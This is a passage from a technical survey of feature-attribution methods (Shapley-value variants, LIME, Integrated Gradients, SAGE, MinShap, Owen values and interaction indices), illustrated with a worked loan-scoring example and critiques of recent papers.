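Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, combine these objections and call the choice a catch-22. The marginal rule evaluates the model on inputs it was never meant to handle. In their example, two features are independent and a third is the product of the other two, so drawing the third separately almost certainly creates an impossible record. The conditional rule avoids this, but it credits features that the model ignores, and with $d$ features it requires knowing $2^d$ distributions. It also makes the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. In the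 health survey, adding body mass index lowered the scores of the other features, although the model was the same.

Dishonest developers can exploit the marginal rule. Kumar and colleagues describe how, in 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. This is worse than the census example, where the marginal score of zero was at least a plausible account of which inputs the network used, because these models do use the protected feature for every real person.

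Lin and colleagues later proved that if two models give the same output for every realistic input, their conditional scores are the same, which explains why the conditional rule resists this trick. The marginal and single-baseline rules guarantee equal scores only if the models agree on all inputs, including impossible ones.

The same paper shows that the conditional rule can be less stable in another way. Suppose a model's output changes by at most $L$ when the input changes by one unit. Under the marginal and single-baseline rules, the same limit holds for the output of every coalition. Under the conditional rule, the limit rises to $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the maximum size of the output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the absent features changes as the present ones change. $M$ is zero for independent features and can be very large when one feature is nearly a combination of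 others. When $M$ is large, two almost identical applicants could get very different conditional scores even from a smooth model.

Defenders of each rule reply by accepting one side of the dilemma. Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's input fields can take any values, so an unusual combination is a legitimate test of the program. This is convincing for a formula that behaves sensibly everywhere, but much less so for a neural network far from its training data. Frye and colleagues accept that conditional scores reflect information rather than the model's algebra, and consider this a merit. To make the computation feasible, they propose training either a generative model to fill in realistic values or a second model to predict the first one's output from incomplete records. Kumar and colleagues had already objected that methods of this kind require a good deal of extra modelling. Errors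 in the extra model become errors in the explanation, and readers can't easily detect them from the scores.

Chen and colleagues answer the paper directly by advising researchers to choose the rule by its purpose. But another result from their leukaemia data weakens the case for conditional scores even in scientific discovery. When the team used a model that spreads weight over correlated genes instead of picking one from each group, the marginal scores recovered more of the 40 genes than before, and about as many as the conditional scores had on the original model. Fitting this model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Researchers who want to learn about genes may therefore do better to change the model than to change the value function.

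The marginal and conditional rules give identical scores when features are independent, and usually similar scores when features are weakly correlated. Where only a few features are tightly linked, scoring them as a group avoids the worst of the impossible combinations. The dilemma is hardest to resolve when many features all depend on one another, as pixels and words do. With text, for example, the analyst must decide whether to delete a word, mask it or substitute a likely one.

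### Using known causes

A conditional average does not distinguish a cause from its effect, because each provides information about the other. Two modifications of the Shapley value use causal knowledge to make this distinction.

Asymmetric Shapley values, the 2019 proposal by Frye and colleagues to count only the orders that put known causes before their effects, keep the conditional value function. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, change the value function to

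$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

This resembles the formula of Janzing and colleagues, but the intervention is now in the world rather than on the form. If income affects debt, setting the income also changes the expected debt, and the calculation includes this change. One can average over all orders or only over those that put causes before their effects.

The model $f=x_1$ shows what these changes do. Take $r=0.8$, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ as before, and suppose that the stated causal relation accounts for the whole correlation:

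| Method | Causal assumption | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | none | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Asymmetric | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Asymmetric | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, all orders | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Causal, all orders | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, all orders | common cause | 1 | 0 |

The −0.6 makes sense if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. We would then expect an $x_1$ of 1.6 when $x_2$ is 2. The actual $x_1$ is only 1, so whatever else determines $x_1$ lowered the output by 0.6.

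The values in this table depend almost entirely on the assumption about which feature is the cause. We can't infer this from the data, because a normal distribution with correlation 0.8 fits equally well in either case. Kumar and colleagues rightly regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation of asymmetric Shapley values. But an analyst who knows the causal direction, for instance because age can't be an effect of income, loses information by ignoring it.

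New causal versions were still appearing in 2026, including *cc-Shapley* (2026) and the method Sun, Liu and colleagues propose in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026). A directed acyclic graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. Sun and colleagues assume that the analyst has the complete diagram, and argue that the existing methods go wrong even then.

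They object that asymmetric Shapley values can never give a cause credit for working together with its effects, because the cause always enters first. In the loan game, the orders that begin with income give income only the 6 points it supplies alone, and debt gets all 4 points that come from income and debt together. They also object to averaging causal values over all orders, because when debt enters before income, debt gets credit for the part of the debt that income brought about.

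Their solution scores the arrows instead of the features. With income and debt as the only features, there are three arrows: from income to debt, from income to the prediction, and from debt to the prediction. The calculation switches the arrows to the applicant's values one at a time, and it must switch the arrow into debt before the arrow out of it. The arrow from income to the prediction may come last, so income can receive part of the credit for the interaction. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

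The paper's numerical example gives no reason to prefer scoring the arrows to using asymmetric orders. In it, a feature $X_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus another random amount drawn the same way, and the output is the larger of the two features. For the record $X_1=1$, $X_2=2$, causal Shapley values over all orders give 3/4 and 5/4, while scoring the arrows gives 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues prefer the second result because $X_1$ contributes to $X_2$, but an asymmetric order that puts $X_1$ first also gives 3/2 and 1/2.

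The calculation also mixes two baselines. It sets the output to 0 when no feature is present, but averages over the random part of $X_2$ once $X_1$ is present. Averaging from the start makes the initial output 1, and the scores over all orders become 1/4 for $X_1$ and 3/4 for $X_2$. Following the arrows or using the asymmetric order then gives each feature 1/2. This is sensible, since $X_1$ and the random amount added to it are each half a point above their averages, but $X_1$ no longer ranks above $X_2$.

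## Other attribution rules and importance over a whole dataset

The simplest alternative to the Shapley value is leave-one-out. It removes one feature from the full record and measures how much the output changes:

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

In the loan game, these are the drops of 13, 13 and 12 points. They add up to 38 instead of 22 because leave-one-out gives each feature the whole dividend of every coalition it belongs to, which counts interactions more than once. Income, for example, gets 6 + 4 + 3 = 13. The 4 points that need both income and debt are included in both features' scores, and the 3 points that need all three features are included in all three scores.

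When features are redundant, leave-one-out scores are too small instead. Suppose a language model answers a question from a text in which ten sentences each state the answer, and any one of them is enough. A coalition is worth 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Deleting a single sentence changes nothing, so every leave-one-out score is zero, although deleting all ten would remove the answer. In the Shapley calculation, sentences are added one at a time in every possible order. The first of the ten to be added supplies the answer, and the other nine add nothing. Each sentence comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 1/10.

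The Shapley values alone don't show the redundancy. Ten sentences that each added a separate tenth would have the same Shapley values, but their leave-one-out scores would be 1/10 instead of zero. Computing both can therefore be useful. Leave-one-out also takes only eleven model runs here, compared with 1,024 for all the coalitions.

### LIME

LIME uses many removals at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier whose outputs the analyst can observe. For a text, it works as follows:

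1. Delete random sets of words to create several thousand variants of the text, and run the model on each.
2. Give each variant $z$ a weight according to its nearness to the original text $x$. The weight is $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A small $\sigma$ means that only close variants count.
3. Select at most $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
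4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only the presence or absence of those words. The coefficients are the attributions.

The limit $K$ keeps the explanation short enough to read. ContextCite, which scores the sentences a language model was given, also fits a sparse linear model.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even rough weights are enough to show an analyst that this classifier has learned something useless.

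Precision matters more when people compare the scores, and the kernel width can change their order. The loan game shows how. Suppose the sample contains each of the eight coalitions once, the linear model has a constant term, and there is no limit on the number of features. The full record has weight 1, and each missing feature multiplies the weight by a fixed factor:

| Factor for each missing feature | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
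|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide kernel) | 8.75 | 5.75 | 6.75 |
| 1/3 | 10.69 | 9.19 | 9.19 |
| close to 0 (very narrow kernel) | 13 | 13 | 12 |

With a very wide kernel, the scores are the averages over equally likely coalitions, and debt ranks below the missed payments. Making the kernel very narrow instead gives the leave-one-out scores, which rank debt above the missed payments. A different set of weights gives the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP uses those weights to estimate them by regression.

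For tabular data, LIME has an additional setting, the number of bins into which it divides each feature's range (four by default). It records only whether a sampled value falls in the same bin as the applicant's value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified version of this procedure on linear models. They found that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the feature's real coefficient, but that the factor of proportionality can be zero. The LIME coefficient compares the average output inside the applicant's bin with the average outside it. If the feature's weighted average is the same inside and outside the bin, its score is zero however much the model depends on it, and changing the kernel width can cause this. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives an example with ten features in which using five bins instead of four moves all the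 coefficients close to zero.

Random sampling is another source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but later tests have had mixed results. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that only three features appeared consistently across 100 runs on one breast cancer record, with 1,000 samples and five selected features per run. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports much better agreement for images. Across ten runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed, the rankings had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

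More samples reduce this noise but don't show which kernel width is right. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off in which a wider kernel makes the scores more stable, but a narrower one lets the linear model fit the nearby outputs better. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), no widely accepted criterion exists for choosing the width when the model's real structure is unknown. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with several widths and see whether the ranking changes.

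### How local is a local score?

Both LIME and the Shapley value can give credit to features that have no effect near the record being explained. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) show this in *Regional Explanations* with models that follow different linear formulas in different regions.

A smaller version has two independent features, a switch $s$ that is equally often −1 and +1, and a number $x$ that averages zero. The model outputs $x$ when $s=+1$ and 0 when $s=-1$. For a record with $x=2$ and $s=-1$, the output is 0, and changing $x$ would not change it. But with $x$ present and $s$ absent, the average output is 1, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for $x$ and −1/2 for $s$.

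These scores make sense as a comparison with other records, because a high $x$ raises the output on average but the switch prevented that for this record. They mislead someone who wants to know which formula the model applied to this record. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping records in which the same features matter for accuracy and giving each record the scores of its group. Their criticism concerns features that the model uses for some records and ignores for others. A feature that the model never uses still gets a Shapley value of zero when features are independent.

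### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient is a purely local score that measures the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly. Gradients are easy to compute for neural networks because training already requires them. In a linear model the gradient is the feature's coefficient, and analysts often multiply it by the feature's value to get an attribution.

This fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a model with one feature, $x$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

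They proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The method satisfies completeness in general, because adding up the small changes along the line gives the total change in output.

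Integrated Gradients uses the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley value, which economists use to divide the cost of a project among people who demand different amounts of it. The ordinary Shapley calculation moves each feature from its baseline value to its final value in a single step. If each feature's change were instead cut into thousands of tiny pieces, and all the pieces were added in random order, about a tenth of every feature's change would be in place once a tenth of the pieces had been added. The features would therefore move together along the straight line from baseline to input that Integrated Gradients follows.

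The two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Take $f=x_1x_2^2$, the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero for both features. On the line, both features equal $\alpha$, so

$$\text{IG}_1=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13,\qquad \text{IG}_2=\int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac23.$$

The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ twice as much because the formula multiplies by it twice. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether $x_2$ can really take intermediate values. For a word that is either in the text or not, the intermediate values don't correspond to any text.

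In another example, from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two features, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, which is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value again gives 1/2 to each. The researchers conceded that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

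They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that treats symmetric features equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One set consists of completeness, linearity, zero attribution for unused features, and a monotonicity condition for symmetric features. Like the Shapley theorems, the result assumes the baseline has already been chosen.

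In practice, Integrated Gradients is faster than the Shapley calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, however many pixels it had, whereas a single ordering of the pixels in the Shapley calculation for a 100 × 100 image requires 10,000 model runs. But Integrated Gradients doesn't suit decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The factor $(x_i-b_i)$ also means that any pixel with the same value as the baseline gets zero attribution. With a black image as the baseline, for example, the black pixels in a picture of a black cat get no credit.

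### Importance over a whole dataset

Global scores can measure how much a feature changes the model's predictions or how much it improves them. Analysts measure improvement with a loss, such as the average squared error, which measures how wrong the predictions are.

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the records and measures how much the loss rises. The mean absolute SHAP value is the average size of a feature's local attributions over the dataset, and it doesn't use the true outcomes.

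SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, applies the Shapley value to the reduction in loss. With $\ell$ for the loss, $Y$ for the true outcome and $f_S$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big].$$

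The scores add up to the difference between the loss from always predicting the average and the loss of the full model.

A bad model shows how the measures differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true outcome is $x_1$, but the model predicts $x_1+x_2$. The last row of the table is leave-one-out for a dataset, in which the analyst trains the best possible model with the feature and another without it.

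| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.80 | how far the feature moves predictions |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | extra loss when the feature has the wrong values |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 | the feature's share of the reduction in loss |
| Leave out and retrain | 1 | 0 | loss that no other feature can prevent |

The mean absolute SHAP value is the same for both features because the model uses them equally. SAGE shows that $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, and its scores add up to zero because this model is no better than always predicting the average. Permutation importance does not reveal this harm because a shuffled $x_2$ is exactly as useless as the original.

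Correlation affects all of these measures. If two features are copies of each other, retraining without one of them doesn't hurt the model's performance, so both look unimportant. Shuffling one of them creates impossible records, in which the copies have different values. A variant called conditional permutation avoids this by drawing the new value from the feature's distribution given the other features. SAGE, like SHAP, requires a choice between the marginal and conditional rules. Covert and colleagues define it with the conditional rule but use the marginal one in practice, which they regard as an undesirable approximation.

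To compare the methods, they drew several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets, retrained a model on each subset, and checked whether the total importance of the included features predicted the model's performance. Leaving out one feature at a time did very badly on images of handwritten digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because removing one pixel hardly changes the performance of a retrained model. SAGE was the best or close to the best on every dataset. But its correlations differed from those of ordinary permutation importance by no more than 0.003, so this test gives little reason to prefer SAGE to the simpler method.

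SAGE may be more useful for finding faults in data. In one experiment, changing call durations from minutes to seconds in the test data lowered a bank marketing model's accuracy, and the SAGE value for duration showed that this feature was responsible.

### Choosing which features to keep

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue against ranking features by their global Shapley values and discarding those at the bottom. They use small invented games in which the Shapley axioms work against the goal of selection.

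In the taxicab example, the Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. Three features get these values when they are worth 3, 7 and 10 alone and any group is worth only as much as its best member, just as a shared taxi's fare depends on its farthest stop. The other two features are unnecessary because the third is worth 10 by itself, but they still get positive scores.

Another of their examples has scores of 2, 4 and 4, which can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose features B and C are each worth 7 alone and still only 7 together, while A is worth nothing alone but raises the value to 10 when it joins one or both of them. A then scores 2, and B and C score 4 each. Keeping the two highest-scoring features gives B and C, worth 7, although A with either of them would be worth 10. The symmetry axiom requires equal scores for B and C, but a good selection needs only one of them.

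The taxicab pattern also arises in ordinary data. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) describe a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 at each step. Used alone, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ reduce the squared error by 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Their Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is known.

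Their method, MinShap, replaces the average over orders with the minimum. In the chain, the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only $X_3$. This works if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Interactions can violate this condition. In the loan game, debt adds 0 points on its own but 13 when it joins the other two features, so taking the minimum would discard it.

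Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from two assumptions: the outcome doesn't influence any feature, and effects don't cancel out by accident. These assumptions aren't quite enough if a relevant cause is missing from the data. Suppose people miss payments either because they are travelling or because they are in financial trouble, and the bank doesn't record financial trouble. Travel alone doesn't help predict default. It does help when combined with missed payments, because a customer who missed payments while travelling is less likely to be in financial trouble. MinShap would drop travel, although the bank's best model would use it.

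In the paper's simulations, with 20 features and four kinds of model, MinShap selected features more accurately than leaving a feature out and retraining, which kept too many. Repeating the leave-out method on random halves of the data made it nearly as accurate as MinShap, but took much longer. Exact copies remain a problem for MinShap. A copy adds nothing once another copy is included, so every copy's minimum contribution is zero, and MinShap would discard all ten redundant sentences.

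Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, instead aim to give correlated features credit for the information they share. They prove that, under squared error, conditional permutation and leaving a feature out and retraining both measure what the feature adds to all the others. They consider this right for selecting features but not for describing which features carry the information. Their method transforms the features into independent ones, measures the importance of those, and passes the scores back to the original features according to how strongly each depends on the independent ones.

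The earlier pair of features with correlation 0.8 shows the difference. If the outcome equals $x_1$, leaving out each feature in turn and retraining attributes 0.36 of the outcome's variance to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. MinShap, which takes the minimum, gives the same result. Disentangled Feature Importance attributes 0.68 to $x_1$ and 0.32 to $x_2$, as does the Shapley value if the value of each subset is the share of variance that the best model can explain using only that subset.

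The new method's advantage over the Shapley value in such cases is therefore that it takes less computation, because it doesn't require a separate model for each subset of features. However, there are many ways to transform correlated features into independent ones, and the scores depend on which one the analyst chooses.

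## Attributions for groups of features

An analyst can give a group of related features one score instead of dividing credit among them. For example, the bank might want one score for the applicant's finances (income and debt together) and another for the missed payments. There are several ways to calculate these scores, and they give different results.

### Three ways to score a group

| Method | Income | Debt | Income and debt together | Missed payments |
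|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the single Shapley values | 9 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| Group as one player | no score | no score | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Owen value | 8.75 | 5.75 | 14.5 | 7.5 |

The simplest method adds up the Shapley values of the group's members, 9 and 6.

The second method treats the group as one player, so income and debt always enter together. This leaves two players and two orders. The group adds 10 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes after the missed payments, an average of 14.5. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proposed this method for explaining predictions.

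The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also keeps the group together but gives each member its own score. It averages each member's contributions over only the orders in which the group's members enter consecutively. In the loan game, this rules out the two orders in which the missed payments come between income and debt. In the remaining four, income contributes 6, 10, 6 and 13 points, and debt contributes 4, 0, 13 and 6. Their averages, 8.75 and 5.75, add up to the 14.5 points that the group gets as one player.

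The difference between 15 and 14.5 comes from how the two methods split dividends. Adding up single-feature scores splits each dividend equally among the features in its coalition, while treating groups as players splits it equally among the groups those features belong to. The methods agree on dividends for one or two features. A single feature's dividend goes to its group, and a pair's dividend goes entirely to one group if both features are in it, or half to each group if they are in different ones. The methods can therefore differ only when an interaction involves three or more features. The loan game has one such dividend, the 3 points that need all three features. Income and debt get 2 of these points as separate features but only 1.5 as one player.

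These are interactions in the game, which may differ from those in the model's formula. Under the marginal rule, a model that combines at most two features at a time has no dividends for larger coalitions. Under the conditional rule, even a linear model can have such dividends if its features are correlated, because what an observer learns about the output from one value depends on which other values they already know.

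Jullum and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with ten normally distributed features, using the conditional rule. For linear models with independent features, the gap was close to zero, even after they added products of two features from different groups. The gap grew as they increased the correlation. They also report a large gap for a model with nonlinear interactions between pairs of independent features, but that model has no dividends for three or more features, so the two methods must give identical scores. The reported gap probably comes from errors in estimating the averages.

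They see no reason to prefer the sum, because it isn't in general the Shapley value of the game between groups and takes longer to compute. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, do prefer the sum for another application, paying people who supply training data. There the players are data points, and a coalition's value is the performance of a model trained on it. If each supplier's data count as one player, a supplier can increase its payment by dividing the data among shell companies. The loan game has the same weakness, since splitting the finances into income and debt raises their total from 14.5 to 15.

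Let $\delta(s)$ be the average gain in performance from adding one more data point to $s$ others. Lee and colleagues prove a result that amounts to this: splitting pays off on average if, for every $s$,

$$\delta(s)+\delta(s+2)>2\,\delta(s+1).$$

In the loan game, the first, second and third features to enter add 3, 6.33 and 12.67 points on average. The increase from the second to the third is 3 points larger than the increase from the first to the second, and this difference is the dividend of all three features.

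To prevent this, they add an axiom called faithfulness, under which a group's score can't depend on how the other players are grouped. The only score that satisfies both this axiom and group versions of the four Shapley axioms is the sum of the members' Shapley values. In the loan game, the axioms give the three separate features their usual scores of 9, 6 and 7. When income and debt merge, faithfulness keeps the score for missed payments at 7, so completeness gives the group the remaining 15.

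Faithfulness is a good requirement when suppliers can gain by splitting up, but it's less convincing for features that record the same fact several times. When the bank's file listed the debt in both dollars and euros, the two entries scored 3.83 points in total, although a single entry had scored 6. Adding their scores keeps this distortion, while treating the entries as one player restores the original game and the debt's score of 6. One player is therefore the better choice when several columns encode one fact. Adding the scores is reasonable when the columns hold separate facts and the bank only wants a shorter report, because combining some scores this way leaves the others unchanged.

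### Why score features together?

When features are correlated, the division of credit between them can depend more on the method than on the model. In the earlier example of a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, the marginal rule gave scores of 1 and 0, while the conditional rule gave 0.2 and 0.8. The pair as a group gets 1 under either rule. Correlation can also make an important factor look minor, because a method may split its importance among many near-copies. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of synonyms in a text and duplicate sensors. It proposes a group version of its score, which measures how consistently features and output move in the same direction.

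Grouping can also remove the choice between the marginal and conditional rules. Suppose that the features form two groups, $G$ and $R$, which are independent of each other. Knowing the values in $G$ then reveals nothing about those in $R$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_G,X_R)\mid X_G=x_G\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_G,X_R)\big].$$

The left side is the conditional value of $G$ and the right side is its marginal value. The same holds for $R$, so each group gets the same score under either rule, however strongly the features within it are correlated.

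With more than two groups, the marginal and conditional rules give the same scores if all the groups are independent of one another. If only one group is independent of the rest, its two scores can still differ. Take the model $f=g\,h_2$, where $g$ is independent of $h_1$ and $h_2$, all three have mean zero, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are jointly normal with correlation 0.8 and standard deviation 1. For the record $g=1$, $h_1=2$, $h_2=1$, the marginal rule gives $g$ a score of 0.5 and the conditional rule gives it 0.77. The scores differ because $g$ is sometimes added when $h_1$ is present and $h_2$ is absent. The expected value of $h_2$ is then 1.6 under the conditional rule and 0 under the marginal rule. Putting $h_1$ and $h_2$ in one group removes this case, and $g$ gets 0.5 under both rules. An independent group also gets the same score under both rules if the model adds its effect to that of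 the other features.

Independent groups also make conditional scores more stable. Lin and colleagues derived the limit $L+2BM$ for the conditional rule, where $M$ can be very large when one feature is nearly a copy of another. If such features belong to the same group and the groups are independent, $M$ is zero for every coalition of groups and the limit falls to $L$, as under the marginal rule.

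Another reason to group features is that removing one pixel or word often barely changes the prediction, as with the ten redundant sentences. Shapley values do share the credit among redundant features, but in images the shares become tiny. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so if they account for 0.9 of a predicted probability, the average pixel gets less than 0.00002. Even small errors in estimating the scores can easily be larger than this. Dividing the photograph into 196 square patches raises the average to about 0.005 per patch. However, blanking out a large patch may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data.

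Fewer scores are also easier to read. Jullum and colleagues trained a model on 10,302 car insurance records to predict whether a customer would make a claim. They sorted its 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. Personal information raised the predicted probability most for a single mother of four, two of whom drove, while track record raised it most for a man with a revoked licence and ten penalty points. The researchers call these explanations simple and intuitive, which is plausible, but they didn't test them on readers. The mother's score doesn't show whether the young drivers mattered more than her 27-mile journey to work. Grouping also reduces computation because the number of coalitions depends on the number of groups.

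The last reason is that features can interact. If a model outputs "high risk" only when an applicant has both heavy debt and missed payments, neither feature has a separate effect on the output. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, but adding or removing one feature never changes the output by 1/2. Adding either one alone changes it by 0, and removing either from the full record changes it by 1.

### The Sum-of-Parts theorems

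You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, formalize this observation as a theorem. They study neural networks that make a prediction by adding up contributions from single features or groups, and these contributions serve as the explanation. To measure how well the contributions describe a target function, they delete every subset of the features. For each subset, the deletion error is the difference between the change in the function's output and the total contribution assigned to the deleted features.

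With heavy debt and missed payments, the scores $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ would have to satisfy three equations:

$$\alpha_1=1,\qquad \alpha_2=1,\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=1.$$

The first two conditions describe deleting one feature, and the third describes deleting both. No pair of scores satisfies all three, and the errors always add up to at least 1. A single group containing both features, with a score of 1, has no error if deleting either feature counts as losing the whole score.

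The general version concerns a product of $d$ features that each equal 0 or 1. You and colleagues write the search for the best single-feature scores as a linear program, which is a standard kind of optimisation problem, and obtain a lower bound on the total error from its dual. They calculated the bound for up to 20 features, fitted a curve and conjectured that it grows exponentially. For an even number of features, the minimum can in fact be calculated exactly. The best scores are $2/d$ for every feature, and the total error is

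$$\binom{d}{d/2}-1,$$

which is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for 20.

You and colleagues conclude from this exponential growth in total error that explanations based on single features are fundamentally incapable of modelling data with many features. The totals exaggerate the problem, because the number of possible deletions also grows exponentially. Averaged over the 1,048,576 subsets of 20 features, the error is about 0.18 on an output that is either 0 or 1, compared with 0.31 for four features. The theorem does establish that no set of single-feature scores can be right for every deletion.

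The total error can also be misleadingly small. If one inserts features into an empty record instead of deleting them from a full one, scoring every feature zero is wrong only for the complete subset. The total error is only 1, although the scores explain nothing. You et al. therefore use a different function for their insertion theorem, the sum of two products that share some features. They again calculate a lower bound above zero and conjecture from a fitted curve that it grows exponentially.

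Their other main theorem is that if a function is a sum of $m$ terms, each of which multiplies a different set of features, then $m$ groups are enough to eliminate both kinds of error. Each group contains the features in one term, and its score is the value of that term. The score counts towards an insertion only if the whole group is present, and towards a deletion if any member is missing.

This is the same idea as dividends. In the loan game, the groups A, C, AB, BC and ABC, with scores of 6, 3, 4, 6 and 3, reproduce all eight coalition values exactly. But that takes five overlapping groups for only three features, and a game with $d$ features can need up to $2^d-1$. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but not that there are few enough to read or that a learning algorithm will find them. The system that You and colleagues built and tested on images and text learns up to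 20 groups per input, and the theorem doesn't show that these are the right ones.

The paper says the problem arises when features are "highly correlated", but its theorems are about functions that multiply features, and they assume nothing about the data's distribution. The problem occurs even when a model multiplies two independent features. It doesn't occur when a model adds two perfectly correlated features and absent features are set to zero, because each feature then changes the output by its own value in every insertion and deletion. Correlation is a good reason to use groups, but it isn't the reason these theorems provide.

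### Scores for interactions

An analyst who doesn't want to merge features can instead report how strongly they interact. The Shapley interaction index measures how much more two features contribute together than separately, averaged over the coalitions of the other features:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\Big]$$

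For income and debt, the term in brackets is 10 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 4 when the missed payments are absent, and 22 − 9 − 9 + 3 = 7 when they are present. The two cases have equal weight, so the index is 5.5. Similar calculations give 7.5 for debt and missed payments and 1.5 for income and missed payments. Debt and missed payments interact most strongly, which suggests that the bank should have grouped these two instead of income and debt.

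The index doesn't satisfy completeness, because the single-feature Shapley values already add up to 22 and the three pairs would add another 14.5. Two later methods score only coalitions up to a maximum size, here two features, and require all the scores to add up to 22. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed the Shapley–Taylor index in 2019, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar proposed Faith-Shap in 2022.

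| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Income and debt | Debt and missed payments | Income and missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | – | – | – | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 5.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Shapley–Taylor gives each single feature its own dividend and assigns the dividends of all larger groups to the pairs, so each pair gets a third of the 3 points that need all three features. Faith-Shap uses the scores that best reproduce the values of all the coalitions, with the same weights as KernelSHAP. In this game its pair scores equal those of the Shapley interaction index, but with more features they generally differ.

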